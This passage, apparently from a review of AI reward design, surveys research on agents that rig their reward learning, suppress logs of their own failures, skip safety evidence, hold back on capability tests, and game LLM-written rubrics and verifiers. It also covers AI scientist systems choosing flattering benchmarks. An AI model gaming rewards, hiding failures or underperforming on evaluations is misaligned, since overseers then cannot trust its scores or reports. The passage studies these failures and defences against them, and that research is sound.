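The middle case fails the test for being uninfluenceable because of the world in which the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor. A child who asks the mother becomes certain that banking is the right career, so banking would have to be right in that world. Medicine would also have to be right, because a child who asks the father becomes certain of that instead.

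A chess example shows why being unriggable is not enough. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white and earns a reward if white wins, or plays black and earns a reward if black wins. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two rewards without swapping sides, so that it earns a reward if its opponent wins. Swapping leaves the odds of each reward function at 50:50, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap every time, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

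A riggable process can also lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose asking the mother costs 1 point under either reward function. The child still asks her, because that yields 9 points and asking the father yields 1. Yet asking her is the worse choice under both the banker and the doctor reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads the best policy into a guaranteed loss of this kind, but that every riggable process does so under some relabelling of its reward functions.

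They then trained agents on a grid of 12 squares. Money lies one square north of the starting point, a stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The standard agent gives each reward function half weight until it reaches one of the parents, then adopts that parent's answer. The comparison agent, which they call counterfactual, treats the mother's answer as correct whether or not it visits her. The results below are the values of the policies each agent learned.

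| The parents' answers | Standard agent, by its own reckoning | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, 50:50 | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Agree, 50:50 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent walks to the mother and asks her even though her answer is certain, because the money counts in full only once she has answered. The second row is more troubling because the agent avoids asking and goes straight for the money. Both parents would certainly say doctor, but as long as the agent asks neither, half of its reward still comes from the banker function. In the third row, it asks the father because he is nearer. It does slightly better than the counterfactual agent by its own measure but about half as well by the mother's answer, so an overseer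 who saw only the agents' own figures would pick the wrong agent.

The comparison favours the counterfactual agent partly by design, since nothing in the story makes the mother a better judge than the father. The experiment illustrates the logic but does not show how often real systems behave this way. The child's situation is an ordinary one, though. For example, a support agent is in the same position if it may ask either the sales manager or the quality manager what counts as "solved".

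As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose tying the reward to something the agent cannot affect. In their example, an agent that must maximise the reward somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago has an uninfluenceable learning process. If it must maximise whatever the envelope contains an hour from now, it can write its own reward. The process becomes uninfluenceable again if the agent must maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody turned the agent on. The agent can still write a note, but that note is not evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained. In general, people pick a default policy and define the right reward as whatever the learning process would have concluded if the agent had followed that policy.

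This moves the choice to whoever picks the default. In the experiment, the default was to walk to the mother, and a default of walking to the father would have made medicine the right career in the first row. People also have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine to apply them. The most awkward limit, which Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, is that a learning process people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable. Overseers generally want to be able to correct a measure after they see it in use, but that ability also gives the agent a reason to influence what they do.

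People's preferences can also change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) calls a reward uninfluenceable if people's preferences would develop the same way under every policy as they would if the system did nothing. A system that talks to people all day seems unlikely to meet that standard.

### Choosing what to observe

Every measure depends on observations, which an agent may also control. In classical decision theory, free information never makes a single decision-maker's best decision worse, because the decision-maker can always ignore it.

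*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips, on a remote machine where logging is off. The installation succeeds half the time. A person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth 0.5 · 1 − 0.5 · 2 = −0.5 on average, so the person should not run it and gets 0. With a log, the person runs it only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. The log is therefore worth 0.5, and an assistant that shares the person's goal will switch logging on even though this reveals its failures.

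If we change only the assistant's reward, so that it loses a point for each failure in the log, it loses half a point on average by switching logging on and nothing by leaving it off. The information is as useful to the person as before, but the assistant now gets more reward by not collecting it.

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) show how to spot such cases from a diagram. A *causal influence diagram* has nodes for the agent's decision, its utility (the quantity it maximises) and other variables, with arrows from causes to effects. An arrow from a variable to the decision means that the agent sees that variable before deciding. A variable X has *value of information* if the best achievable utility is higher with an arrow from X to the decision than without one. The diagram alone can rule this out by showing that X adds no information about the utility the agent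 can affect, beyond what its other observations provide. In their example of a university predicting applicants' grades, an applicant's high school has value of information, while gender, which is assumed not to affect grades, has none.

This definition covers only variables that the decision does not affect. It covers whether the installation worked when the decision is whether to run the experiment, but not the number of failures in the log when the decision is whether to keep a log. For variables that the agent can affect, Everitt and colleagues define an *instrumental control incentive*, meaning that the agent can gain utility through its effect on the variable. Such an incentive is possible exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the utility. The chain from "keep a log" to "recorded failures" to "score" meets this condition.

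The diagram also suggests breaking the chain as a fix. Everitt and colleagues apply this to a recommender that could get more clicks by changing its users' opinions. They would reward it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the users' original preferences, so changing opinions would no longer increase its reward. The equivalent for the log would be to score the assistant on failures that somebody else looks for. A diagram cannot show how strong an incentive is, and its conclusions are reliable only if its arrows are correct.

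Recorded harm is roughly true harm multiplied by the share of it that anyone finds, so halving that share lowers the record as much as halving the harm. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury* (Mohan, Guru and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of patients who received drugs to prevent blood clots after a severe head injury. Clots were recorded in 5.5% of patients where doctors tested only on suspicion, 15.1% with one routine scan, and 20.7% with scans twice a week. These were different patients in different hospitals, and only one study used each kind of routine scan, so more searching may not explain the whole difference. Still, a ranking by recorded clots would put the hospitals that looked least at the top. *Beyond the operating room* cites a study in which recorded rates of surgical infection also rose with the quality of the audit.

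*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) gave four language models written scenarios, in areas such as health care and fraud detection, where they could choose whether to inspect safety evidence before launching a system. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150 points, and stopping earned nothing. Claude Opus 4.8 inspected the evidence in 96.3% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72.3%, GPT-5.5 in 68.4% and o3 in 48.3%.

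Skipping an inspection can be the better choice under these rules. If every issue would have caused a failure, and a model that finds one stops the launch, then inspecting gains an average of 150 points times the probability of an issue, before any deduction for inspecting. That gain is 15 points when the probability is 10% and 105 points when it is 70%, so a 60-point deduction is worth accepting only in the second case. But raising the stated probability from 10% to 70% changed the models' inspection rates by at most 21 percentage points. The severity of the possible harm had a much larger effect.

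In a further test on 50 selected scenarios, Tafveez separated the cost of inspecting from the duty to act on what was found. All four models always inspected when it was free and carried no obligations. A cost of 60 points cut the rates to between 18% and 72%. When inspecting was free but could oblige the model to fix what it found, with a risk of delay or cancellation, o3's rate fell to 40%. Removing the risk of cancellation while keeping the duty raised it to 86%. The models seem to have avoided evidence mostly when it cost a lot of points or threatened the reward for launching. They rarely explained a choice as a wish not to know, although Tafveez also found that their explanations often left out factors that had changed their decisions. The scenarios were hypothetical and the points imaginary, so the rates may not carry over to real work. The models' sensitivity to cost probably does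 carry over, and a system that allocates its own budget for checking in effect sets that cost.

### When withholding observations helps people

Hiding information is not always a sign of bad goals. Emmons and colleagues find that even an assistant that shares a person's goals completely must sometimes do it. They call an action *observation-interfering* if another action would have had the same effects on the world while leaving the person better informed.

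In one case, a person asks for a list of the available CUDA versions, some of which will not work with the other software on the machine. The assistant knows which ones but cannot say so. The best it can do is remove them from the list, so that whatever the person picks will work.

In another case, a person has to choose between two settings for a command. One is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, which are equally likely. The full manual shows which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that people choose wrongly more often when the options seem close in value. With the summary, the person compares an expected 4 with 0, chooses correctly 98% of the time, and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, the person compares 1 with 0 half the time, chooses wrongly in 27% of those cases, and gets 3.86 on average.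 The summary's small advantage depends entirely on this model of human error.

In the third case, the assistant is trying to learn whether a person prefers machines built for graphics chips or for ordinary processors, but both available machines are built for ordinary processors. It makes one appear to be built for graphics chips and observes which one the person picks. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs about the world. Most people who were shown a false description without being told of the policy would probably still call it deception.

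The theorems narrow down when interference is needed. If people respond optimally, an assistant never needs to interfere when it knows nothing beyond what the person can see, or when it can freely tell the person what it knows. A person who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. In a simulation where a person picked one of five products, hiding products lowered the average result when the assistant had no private information, but hiding more of them began to raise it as the assistant's private information grew. If the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one product, in effect making the choice itself.

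When an agent leaves something out of a report, overseers can reasonably ask what it knew that they didn't, why it could not tell them, and what rule it used. These theorems also assume that the assistant and the person have the same reward. The assistant that loses a point for each logged failure does not meet that assumption, so the theorems do not justify its omissions.

### The case for letting the system choose

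Private knowledge is also the strongest reason to let a system choose a measure. If customers stop replying because a support agent's answers are full of links, the agent, which reads every conversation, is better placed than a manager who reads a handful to notice that silence no longer means the problem was solved.

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, models a situation of this kind. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, which the human operator cannot see. The operator knows how much a toppled stack would matter compared with a faster pick, which the robot does not know. Given the operator's values, the grab is worth −840 on average if the shelf is damaged and +430 if it is sound. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of damage, so the grab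 looks worthwhile:

0.70 · 430 − 0.30 · 840 = +49

If the robot expects the operator to approve the grab on this basis whatever it does, it has no reason to accept the penalty for asking, so it goes ahead and the stack falls. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has seen damage, the operator takes the question as a warning and stops the grab. Tong calculates that this understanding raises the average score by 96 points compared with a robot that never asks, even though each question deducts 100 points.

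The knowledge needed to choose a measure is divided in much the same way. The system may know what each measure picks up in practice, while people know what the outcomes are worth to them. If either side chooses alone, the other's knowledge goes unused. This argument depends on the system knowing something that people don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves a related result about an assistant that can act or wait for a person's decision. If the assistant's observations are only a degraded version of the person's, it loses nothing by always waiting.

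An invented example shows how much the system's reasons for choosing matter. Suppose customer silence is the better measure for some products and the absence of repeat tickets is better for others. The right measure leads to a policy that solves 700 problems in 1,000, and the wrong one leads to a policy that solves 550. A manager picks the right measure for 60% of products, while an agent that has read the conversations could pick it for 90%.

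| Who chooses, and on what basis | Problems solved per 1,000, on average |
|---|---|
| The manager | 640 |
| The agent, by what it knows about the customers | 685 |
| The agent, by which measure will give it the higher score, if that is always the wrong one | 550 |

The agent's knowledge is worth 45 problems per 1,000, but always choosing by score loses 135. If a share s of the agent's choices follow the score, its average is 685 − 135s, which is higher than the manager's only when s is below one third. An agent that is much better informed than the manager can therefore still choose worse.

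The most important condition for delegating the choice of measure is that the choice must not depend on the score the system will receive. Making the system commit to a measure before it sees any results helps, because it cannot then pick one that happened to turn out well. But a system that can predict which measure will give it a high score can still commit to that one in advance. To prevent this, the system's own reward must not depend on which measure it chooses.

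*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) models a similar link in capability tests. In the model, an agent whose test results affect its later deployment holds back, and holds back more as the results gain weight in that decision. When the results have no weight, the agent performs at its full ability on the same test. A measure must influence some decisions to be useful, but it can guide decisions about the work without determining the reward of the system that chose it. One system can choose the measure while another does the work, or the chooser's reward can depend on something it cannot edit, such as the business metrics used to evaluate YouTube's recommender agents.

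The system also has to learn what people value and explain its choice of measure in a way they can act on. Tong's robot helps the operator only because its question has an agreed meaning. A support agent that switches its measure from silence to repeat tickets should be able to point to the conversations that prompted the change.

Somebody has to compare the measure with real outcomes. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes RubricForge, a system that writes rubrics for judging the work of AI agents. It derives them from past attempts, each labelled with whether it really succeeded. According to the paper, these labels keep the rubrics from drifting towards rewarding fluent writing, as a generic judge without labels tends to do. The system's choice of criteria helped only because it had the true results to learn from.

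Real outcomes can take a very long time to expose a bad measure. In Lo and Zhao's model, they eventually correct a population of agents with a faulty evaluator, because agents that behave correctly multiply faster. Behaviour in the model is a single number. If the right value is 0.6 and the evaluator aims at 0.5, then at the long-run rate the population needs about 114 generations to eliminate 99% of its loss. If the evaluator aims at 0.55, it needs about 450, because the smaller error does less damage in each generation and so gives the correct agents less of an advantage.

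## What happens when a language model writes the reward or the scoring criteria?

Training a robot by reinforcement learning involves two measures, and engineers used to write both. The reward function scores the robot's behaviour while it practises, and the robot learns from that score. The fitness function scores the trained robot, so engineers can see which of several reward functions worked best. Language models began writing reward functions in 2023 and, in at least one system, fitness functions in 2025.

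### From the reward to the fitness function

Nvidia's Eureka (2023) gave a language model the source code of a simulated environment and asked for a batch of reward functions in Python. It trained a policy with each one, kept the best, and gave the model a text summary of how each reward component had changed during training so that the model could write better versions. On most tasks, the resulting reward functions beat those written by human experts.

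Eureka searched for the reward function r that maximises F(π_r), where π_r is the policy trained on r and F is the fitness function. People had to supply F, which can be difficult. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* that a fitness function is not always available, and that designing one is not necessarily simpler than designing the reward.

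Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, tried to remove this requirement. Their system, LEARN-Opt, dates from November 2025 and derives F from a text description of the robot and a one-line objective, such as making a four-legged robot run forward as fast as possible. It works like this:

1. A generator model writes eight candidate reward functions. The system trains a policy with each in simulation and records how the robot moves.
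2. A planner model reasons about what good behaviour would look like and proposes a metric.
3. A coder model turns the metric into a program and runs it on the recordings. It also writes a ranking function, which orders the candidates by their results. The two programs together make up one *analyser*.
4. The system repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has a council of three analysers. Each picks its preferred candidate, and the majority wins.
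5. The generator receives the winner's code and metric values and writes eight variations. The same council votes on these, and so on for five rounds.

LEARN-Opt derives its measure from a description but does not revise it when results are poor, because the council's programs stay the same after the first round. The vote offers some protection against one analyser with an odd metric, but much less against an error that all three share, which is a real possibility when they come from the same model and the same description.

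### Did LEARN-Opt do without human metrics?

Cardenoso and Caarls compared LEARN-Opt with Eureka on five simulated tasks, running each method ten times per task. Each run produced one reward function. They used it to train new policies from four random seeds that were not part of the search, then scored these policies with metrics they had defined themselves, such as running speed. In the table below, "default" is the reward function that comes with the simulator, and the last column shows a variant of LEARN-Opt that used these human-defined metrics instead of the council.

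| Task and human metric | Default | Eureka, best run | LEARN-Opt, best run | Eureka, average run | LEARN-Opt, average run | LEARN-Opt with human metrics, average run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole: angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 4.52 | 3.40 | 5.02 | 5.59 | 6.88 |
| Hover a quadcopter: distance from goal (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
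| Make an "ant" run: speed | 7.04 | 7.82 | 8.07 | 5.55 | 5.30 | 7.01 |
| Make a humanoid run: speed | 5.79 | 5.90 | 5.42 | 3.99 | 4.46 | 4.53 |
| Open a cabinet: share of steps with the drawer open | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

LEARN-Opt's best run beat Eureka's on three tasks and came close on the other two. Both methods' average runs did worse than the default reward on every task. Eureka's poor result on the cabinet task probably has little to do with metrics, since Cardenoso and Caarls traced it to a mismatch between the task's objective and the source code Eureka received.

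The best of the ten runs was the one with the highest score on the human metrics, which matters a lot for the claim that LEARN-Opt needs no such metrics. The council chooses among candidates within a run, but no part of the system chooses among ten finished runs, each with its own council, so a user without their own metric couldn't tell which run to keep. They would get something like the average column, where the ant runs at 5.30, compared with 7.04 under the default reward. The best-run figures also slightly overstate the performance of both methods, because the same four seeds were used to pick the best run and to score it.

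Cardenoso and Caarls also used human metrics to decide how many analysers and metrics to use, by checking the council's choices against the human metrics on 150 sets of earlier results. Adding analysers improved the agreement, with little gain beyond three, while adding metrics reduced it. So LEARN-Opt can run without human metrics, but the evidence that it works well depends on people having used them to configure it and select its output. A fairer test would be to have a council vote across the ten finished runs before anyone looks at the human metrics.

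The table's last column gives some idea of how much the derived metrics hurt performance. With human metrics instead, the ant's average speed rose from 5.30 to 7.01, and the standard deviation between runs fell from 2.50 to 0.41. The quadcopter also improved a lot. The humanoid and the cabinet hardly changed, and the pole's results got worse, though they varied widely. On some tasks, derived metrics seem to have led to good reward functions about as often as human ones did, but they were much less reliable on others.

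Metrics for these tasks are also easy to derive. The description of the pole task given to the model defines "upright" as a pole angle of zero, which already supplies most of the human metric, the squared difference between the angle and zero. A goal like "solve customers' problems" doesn't indicate what to measure.

Ma and colleagues took a different approach to training AI drivers to win races fairly in the video game Gran Turismo, a goal that is hard to put into a formula. A model that can interpret video compares recordings of the trained drivers two at a time, and a statistical model turns its preferences into a ranking. A person then watches the winner and comments before the next round. The resulting drivers were competitive with GT Sophy, a champion-level agent trained with a reward that experts had refined over time. The person judged actual driving in every round, which LEARN-Opt's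 users never do. However, the system also uses the model's past preferences to discard new reward functions before training, so a consistent error in those preferences could eliminate good candidates before the person sees any results.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

Most of what language models produce has no speed or angle to measure. For a medical answer or a research summary, developers increasingly use a *rubric*, a weighted list of criteria. A *verifier*, usually another language model, decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the weighted total becomes the reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the normalised score as

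R = [ Σ w · g (over criteria with w > 0) + Σ |w| · (1 − g) (over criteria with w < 0) ] / Σ |w|

Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the verifier decides that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. Criteria with negative weights describe faults, so an answer earns those points by avoiding the faults. The score is always between 0 and 1.

A rubric for a support answer might have three criteria: the answer explains how to reset the password (weight 5), links to the help page (3), and contains a false statement (−2). An answer with no false statement earns 2 points. A short, correct answer without a link therefore scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7, while a longer answer with a link and a false statement scores (5 + 3 + 0)/10 = 0.8. The longer answer scores higher even though the verifier made no mistake, because the rubric gives a link more weight than a false statement. Verifier mistakes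 can also distort the score. An answer that only assures the customer that resetting a password is easy should score 0.2, but it scores 0.7 if the verifier accepts the assurance as an explanation.

### A bad verifier and a bad rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues separated these two failures in an experiment. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions, using rubrics from RubricHub, a collection generated automatically from reference answers. In some runs the verifier was GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and fairly inaccurate, and in others the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies provided a reference for comparison.

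To detect verifier failure, the researchers had the panel grade the same answers with the same rubric. Among the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit, they measured the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it did not rise and stayed between 15% and 28%. The errors fell into three groups of similar size. The verifier accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited content that the answer never stated, or accepted content that was only roughly on topic.

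To detect a faulty rubric, the panel compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong verifier with answers from the same model before training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. A better verifier could not have prevented this, because the trained model's answers did satisfy more of the criteria.

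The likely cause is that about 90% of the criteria's weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while under 9% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. Doctors have the same difficulty, although the rubrics physicians wrote for HealthBench, a medical benchmark, are less lopsided, with 76.1% of the weight rewarding presence and 22.5% rewarding absence.

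This is strong evidence that the two failures are distinct. It is weaker evidence of how much harm each does in general, because the trained models were small, each configuration was trained once, and the panel consisted of language models, which may share some of the verifiers' faults.

In practice the two failures can be hard to tell apart. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers that had earned credit and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that a particular criterion required, leaving only general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases where it had credited the full answer, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. In one example, a criterion required the model to ask where a patient lived, but the verifier accepted an answer that only mentioned that guidelines differ between regions. The verifier was wrong, but loose wording makes such mistakes more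 likely. The answer plainly does not ask for the patient's location, though it arguably "considers the patient's location".

### What generated criteria get wrong

A language model that writes a rubric may add requirements nobody stated. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) call these "phantom criteria" in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* and often found them in rubrics for agents that carry out tasks on websites. An agent that does exactly what the user asked then loses points, and an agent trained on such a rubric would learn to do things the user didn't ask for.

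Rosset and colleagues also found that a model which writes the rubric and scores the work in a single step tends to fit the criteria to what the agent did. This amounts to choosing a measure after seeing the results, and it leaves no trace because the finished rubric looks like any other. (People's criteria also change as they see more work, sometimes for good reasons.) To prevent this, the researchers had the model write the rubric from the task alone, before seeing the agent's work. Because no rubric can list every unwanted action in advance, they added a separate check for actions the user never requested, such as buying a warranty along with a product.

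Omissions are harder to notice. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers, each with a rubric that experts wrote from the instruction alone. For instance, a request for a walking tour for elderly people implies rest breaks and accessible routes even though it mentions neither. Judges that used their own rubrics picked the better answer less often than judges that used the experts' rubrics, a gap in accuracy of 27%, and extra computation did not close it. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary requests, because *RubricBench* deliberately uses difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer is longer or better formatted.

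Generated rubrics are fairly consistent within one model but differ considerably between models, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models tend to write generic rubrics without examples, and that showing a model existing rubrics for similar questions brought its criteria closer to those written by humans.

A criterion can also be wrong. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions that cannot be answered from the supplied evidence. One required a single figure for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents reported no trials of ivermectin for preventing infection and gave no such probability, so an honest answer has to explain why there is no figure. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%",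 on the reasoning that no trials meant no chance of prevention. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

Qin and colleagues counted a rubric as exploited when a dishonest answer scored at least as high as an honest one. Across 150 questions, between 8% and 26% of the rubrics from each of eleven models were exploited. On the 45 hardest questions, rubrics that followed a prepared statement of what the evidence allowed were never exploited, so these questions can be graded properly. However, the models were not given those statements or any hint that a question might be unanswerable.

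The percentages are unreliable because another language model decided which answers were dishonest. Qin and colleagues kept one model's 45 rubrics, the answers and the scores the same and changed only the set-up of that final check. The exploitation rate was 33.3%, 75.6% or 66.7%, depending on the set-up. The finding that generated rubrics contain exploitable errors is therefore safer to rely on than any particular rate.

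Using a stronger model does not remove the problem. In *EnvOpt* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent based on GPT-6 Astra wrote practice tasks for smaller models, and the verifiers that decided whether a model had completed each task. Training on these tasks lowered the smallest model's average test score from 22.1% to 20.3%. Some verifiers gave rewards that did not match the task's requirements, though the agent also made other mistakes, such as writing tasks that were too easy to teach anything. When the researchers added an independent reviewer, trial runs and better records of each task's purpose, the smallest model's score rose 16.2 points above its level before training.

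### Can better rubrics prevent the hacking?

*Rubric dropout* makes the scoring criteria less predictable without changing them. At every training step, the system randomly removes some criteria from the reward, and it removes the same ones for all answers to a given prompt so that their scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the reward only some of the time. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an inexpensive verifier for training and a stronger judge for evaluation on separate questions.

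When no criteria were dropped, the stronger judge's score for the medical answers peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training verifier's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%. Dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. These results are for the largest model, and the gains for smaller models were mixed. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none.

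Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria measure the same thing and each is independently removed with 50% probability, both disappear in only 25% of steps. Always keeping or removing them together raises this to 50%, and worked better in both subjects and at every model size.

Dropout slows the decline but does not stop it. In science the score still fell by 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The peak scores were close with and without dropout, so stopping at the right moment would achieve much of the same benefit. The training reward can't show when to stop, because it keeps rising after the peak. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that can, and it requires no outside judge. They had the trained model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers when the rubric was hidden.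 In all four of their main runs, this difference stopped shrinking within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's scores.

Dropout also cannot add a criterion that the rubric lacks. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds missing criteria before training begins by searching for bad answers that the rubric rewards. One model writes an answer that gets full marks but contains a defect. For example, the answer might correctly name Paris as the capital of France but place the city in Asia. A second model confirms that the defect is serious, and a third revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria remain. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

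The repaired rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score in 77.1% of comparisons, up from 70.1% for rubrics the same model wrote in one go. When the model only described possible weaknesses, without writing an answer that exploited them, the resulting rubrics scored 71.7%. Testing against an actual bad answer apparently helps. Models trained on the repaired rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of generating rubrics, but often by small margins. On one general test, the smallest model scored 65.2 after training on repaired rubrics and 63.4 after training on the originals. A language model also decides which defects count, so defects it overlooks remain in the finished rubric.

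A third option is to revise the rubric during training, as new ways to game it appear. The criteria could then drift towards whatever the model already does. Fan and Yoon guard against this by keeping the original rubric's requirements fixed and allowing only changes that clarify the wording and improve agreement with reference judgments on held-out cases. They also use a stricter score, the lowest of three ratings for whether the answer satisfies the criterion, contains the required content and supports that content. The combined method improved accuracy on a test of medical questions by 6 to 20 points over training with an ordinary verifier.

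People may still be needed to find the main ideas. Rosset and colleagues had an automated research agent build a verifier from scratch, and the agent reached about 70% of the quality of the human expert's version in about 5% of the time. It mostly made small changes and missed the structural decisions that had helped the expert most. However, when the agent started from the expert's best version, it improved that version further.

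### What a learner gains from seeing the criteria

A system that writes its own criteria has access to them, as does a coding agent that writes its own tests. *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment that shows how this access can affect a score, although people wrote the criteria in that experiment.

The experiment used a simulated two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra wrote the code that moved it, and a second agent, based on Claude Opus 5.5, built up a library of skills and notes over five rounds of practice. In one version, the second agent saw what the robot did and whether each attempt succeeded. In the other, it also read the program that judged success. The benchmark's criteria often included requirements that were missing from the instruction. In one task, for example, the robot had to press a blue button exactly twice between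 two groups of red-button presses.

For 16 tasks with this kind of mismatch, the researchers rewrote the criteria to match the instruction, then judged the same attempts against both the original and the rewritten criteria.

| | Learner that read the original criteria | Learner that saw only success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Success under the original criteria | 51.6% | 27.8% |
| Success under criteria faithful to the instruction | 45.0% | 47.2% |

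In the first row, reading the criteria appears to have nearly doubled the learner's success. In the second row, that advantage is gone, and the small difference in the other direction is within the noise. On nine further tasks whose criteria already matched the instruction, reading the criteria also made no clear difference (80.6% against 83.3%).

Swapping the criteria produced the same pattern. On ten of the tasks, when a learner had read the original criteria, its library scored 57.0% under those and 45.0% under the rewritten ones. When a learner had read the rewritten criteria, its library scored 65.0% under those and 13.5% under the originals. The second drop is larger because the original criteria contain rules that this learner could not have known.

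Reading the criteria is not necessarily cheating. If a customer wants the blue button pressed twice, a learner that finds this out is more useful. Huang and colleagues accept that some of what a learner finds in the criteria is legitimate knowledge that belongs in the instruction, but they object to counting it as skill at the instructed task. They wrote the "faithful" criteria themselves, for one benchmark, and their estimate of how far the advantage shrank is imprecise (25.9 points, with a 95% interval from 4.7 to 54.4).

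Results on ten tasks that neither learner had practised support their interpretation, though less decisively. The robot succeeded in 65 of 200 attempts with no library, 71 with a library from learners that had read the criteria, and 80 with a library from learners that had seen only success or failure. About a third of the notes from learners that had read the criteria referred to the criteria's code, which is of little use in a task with different criteria.

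## Do AI agents report the outcomes that flatter their results?

An agent that runs an experiment usually produces more numbers than it can report. It may have tried several datasets, computed a few metrics and split the results by subgroup, and it will lead its report with some of these and leave out others. *P-hacking* means searching through analyses until one is statistically significant, which usually requires a *p-value* (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect) of 5% or less.

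An agent can produce a flattering report for different reasons. It may follow a careless default, such as using the first item on a list, and the result may happen to look good. It may be doing what the user asked. Or some part of the system may pick the result with the highest score. Experiments can partly separate these causes by changing the results, the request or the order of a list while keeping everything else the same.

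### Choosing a benchmark before any results exist

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two "AI scientist" systems that propose a research idea, run the experiments and write the paper. The researchers invented a task that could not have appeared in either system's training data. The task was to sort strings of coloured shapes into "accept" and "reject" according to a hidden rule, which might require exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol.

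They then built 20 benchmarks (datasets for testing a method) of steadily increasing difficulty, gave each a meaningless five-letter name and shuffled the list before every run. The systems had to choose four benchmarks after seeing each one's name and previous best score. These scores were higher for the easier benchmarks.

Agent Laboratory chose benchmarks in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it picked the first four on the list. Random choice would produce this result about once in 4,845 runs. With the previous scores removed, the share was still 79.6%. The list was in random order, so picking the first four did not favour easy or hard benchmarks.

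The AI Scientist v2 did respond to the scores. It chose from the easiest fifth of the benchmarks 47.1% of the time when it saw the scores and 18.0% of the time when it didn't, close to the 20% expected from random choice. These percentages cover only the research ideas that named a benchmark, which were 350 and 308 out of 1,000 in each condition.

This may not have been an attempt to look good. A method tested on easy benchmarks will reach a high accuracy, but a high previous score is also harder to beat, and the system had not yet run any tests that could show where its own method would do well. It may have treated a high score as a sign of a good benchmark. Readers of the resulting paper would still learn little about how the method handles hard cases.

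### Two equally good metrics

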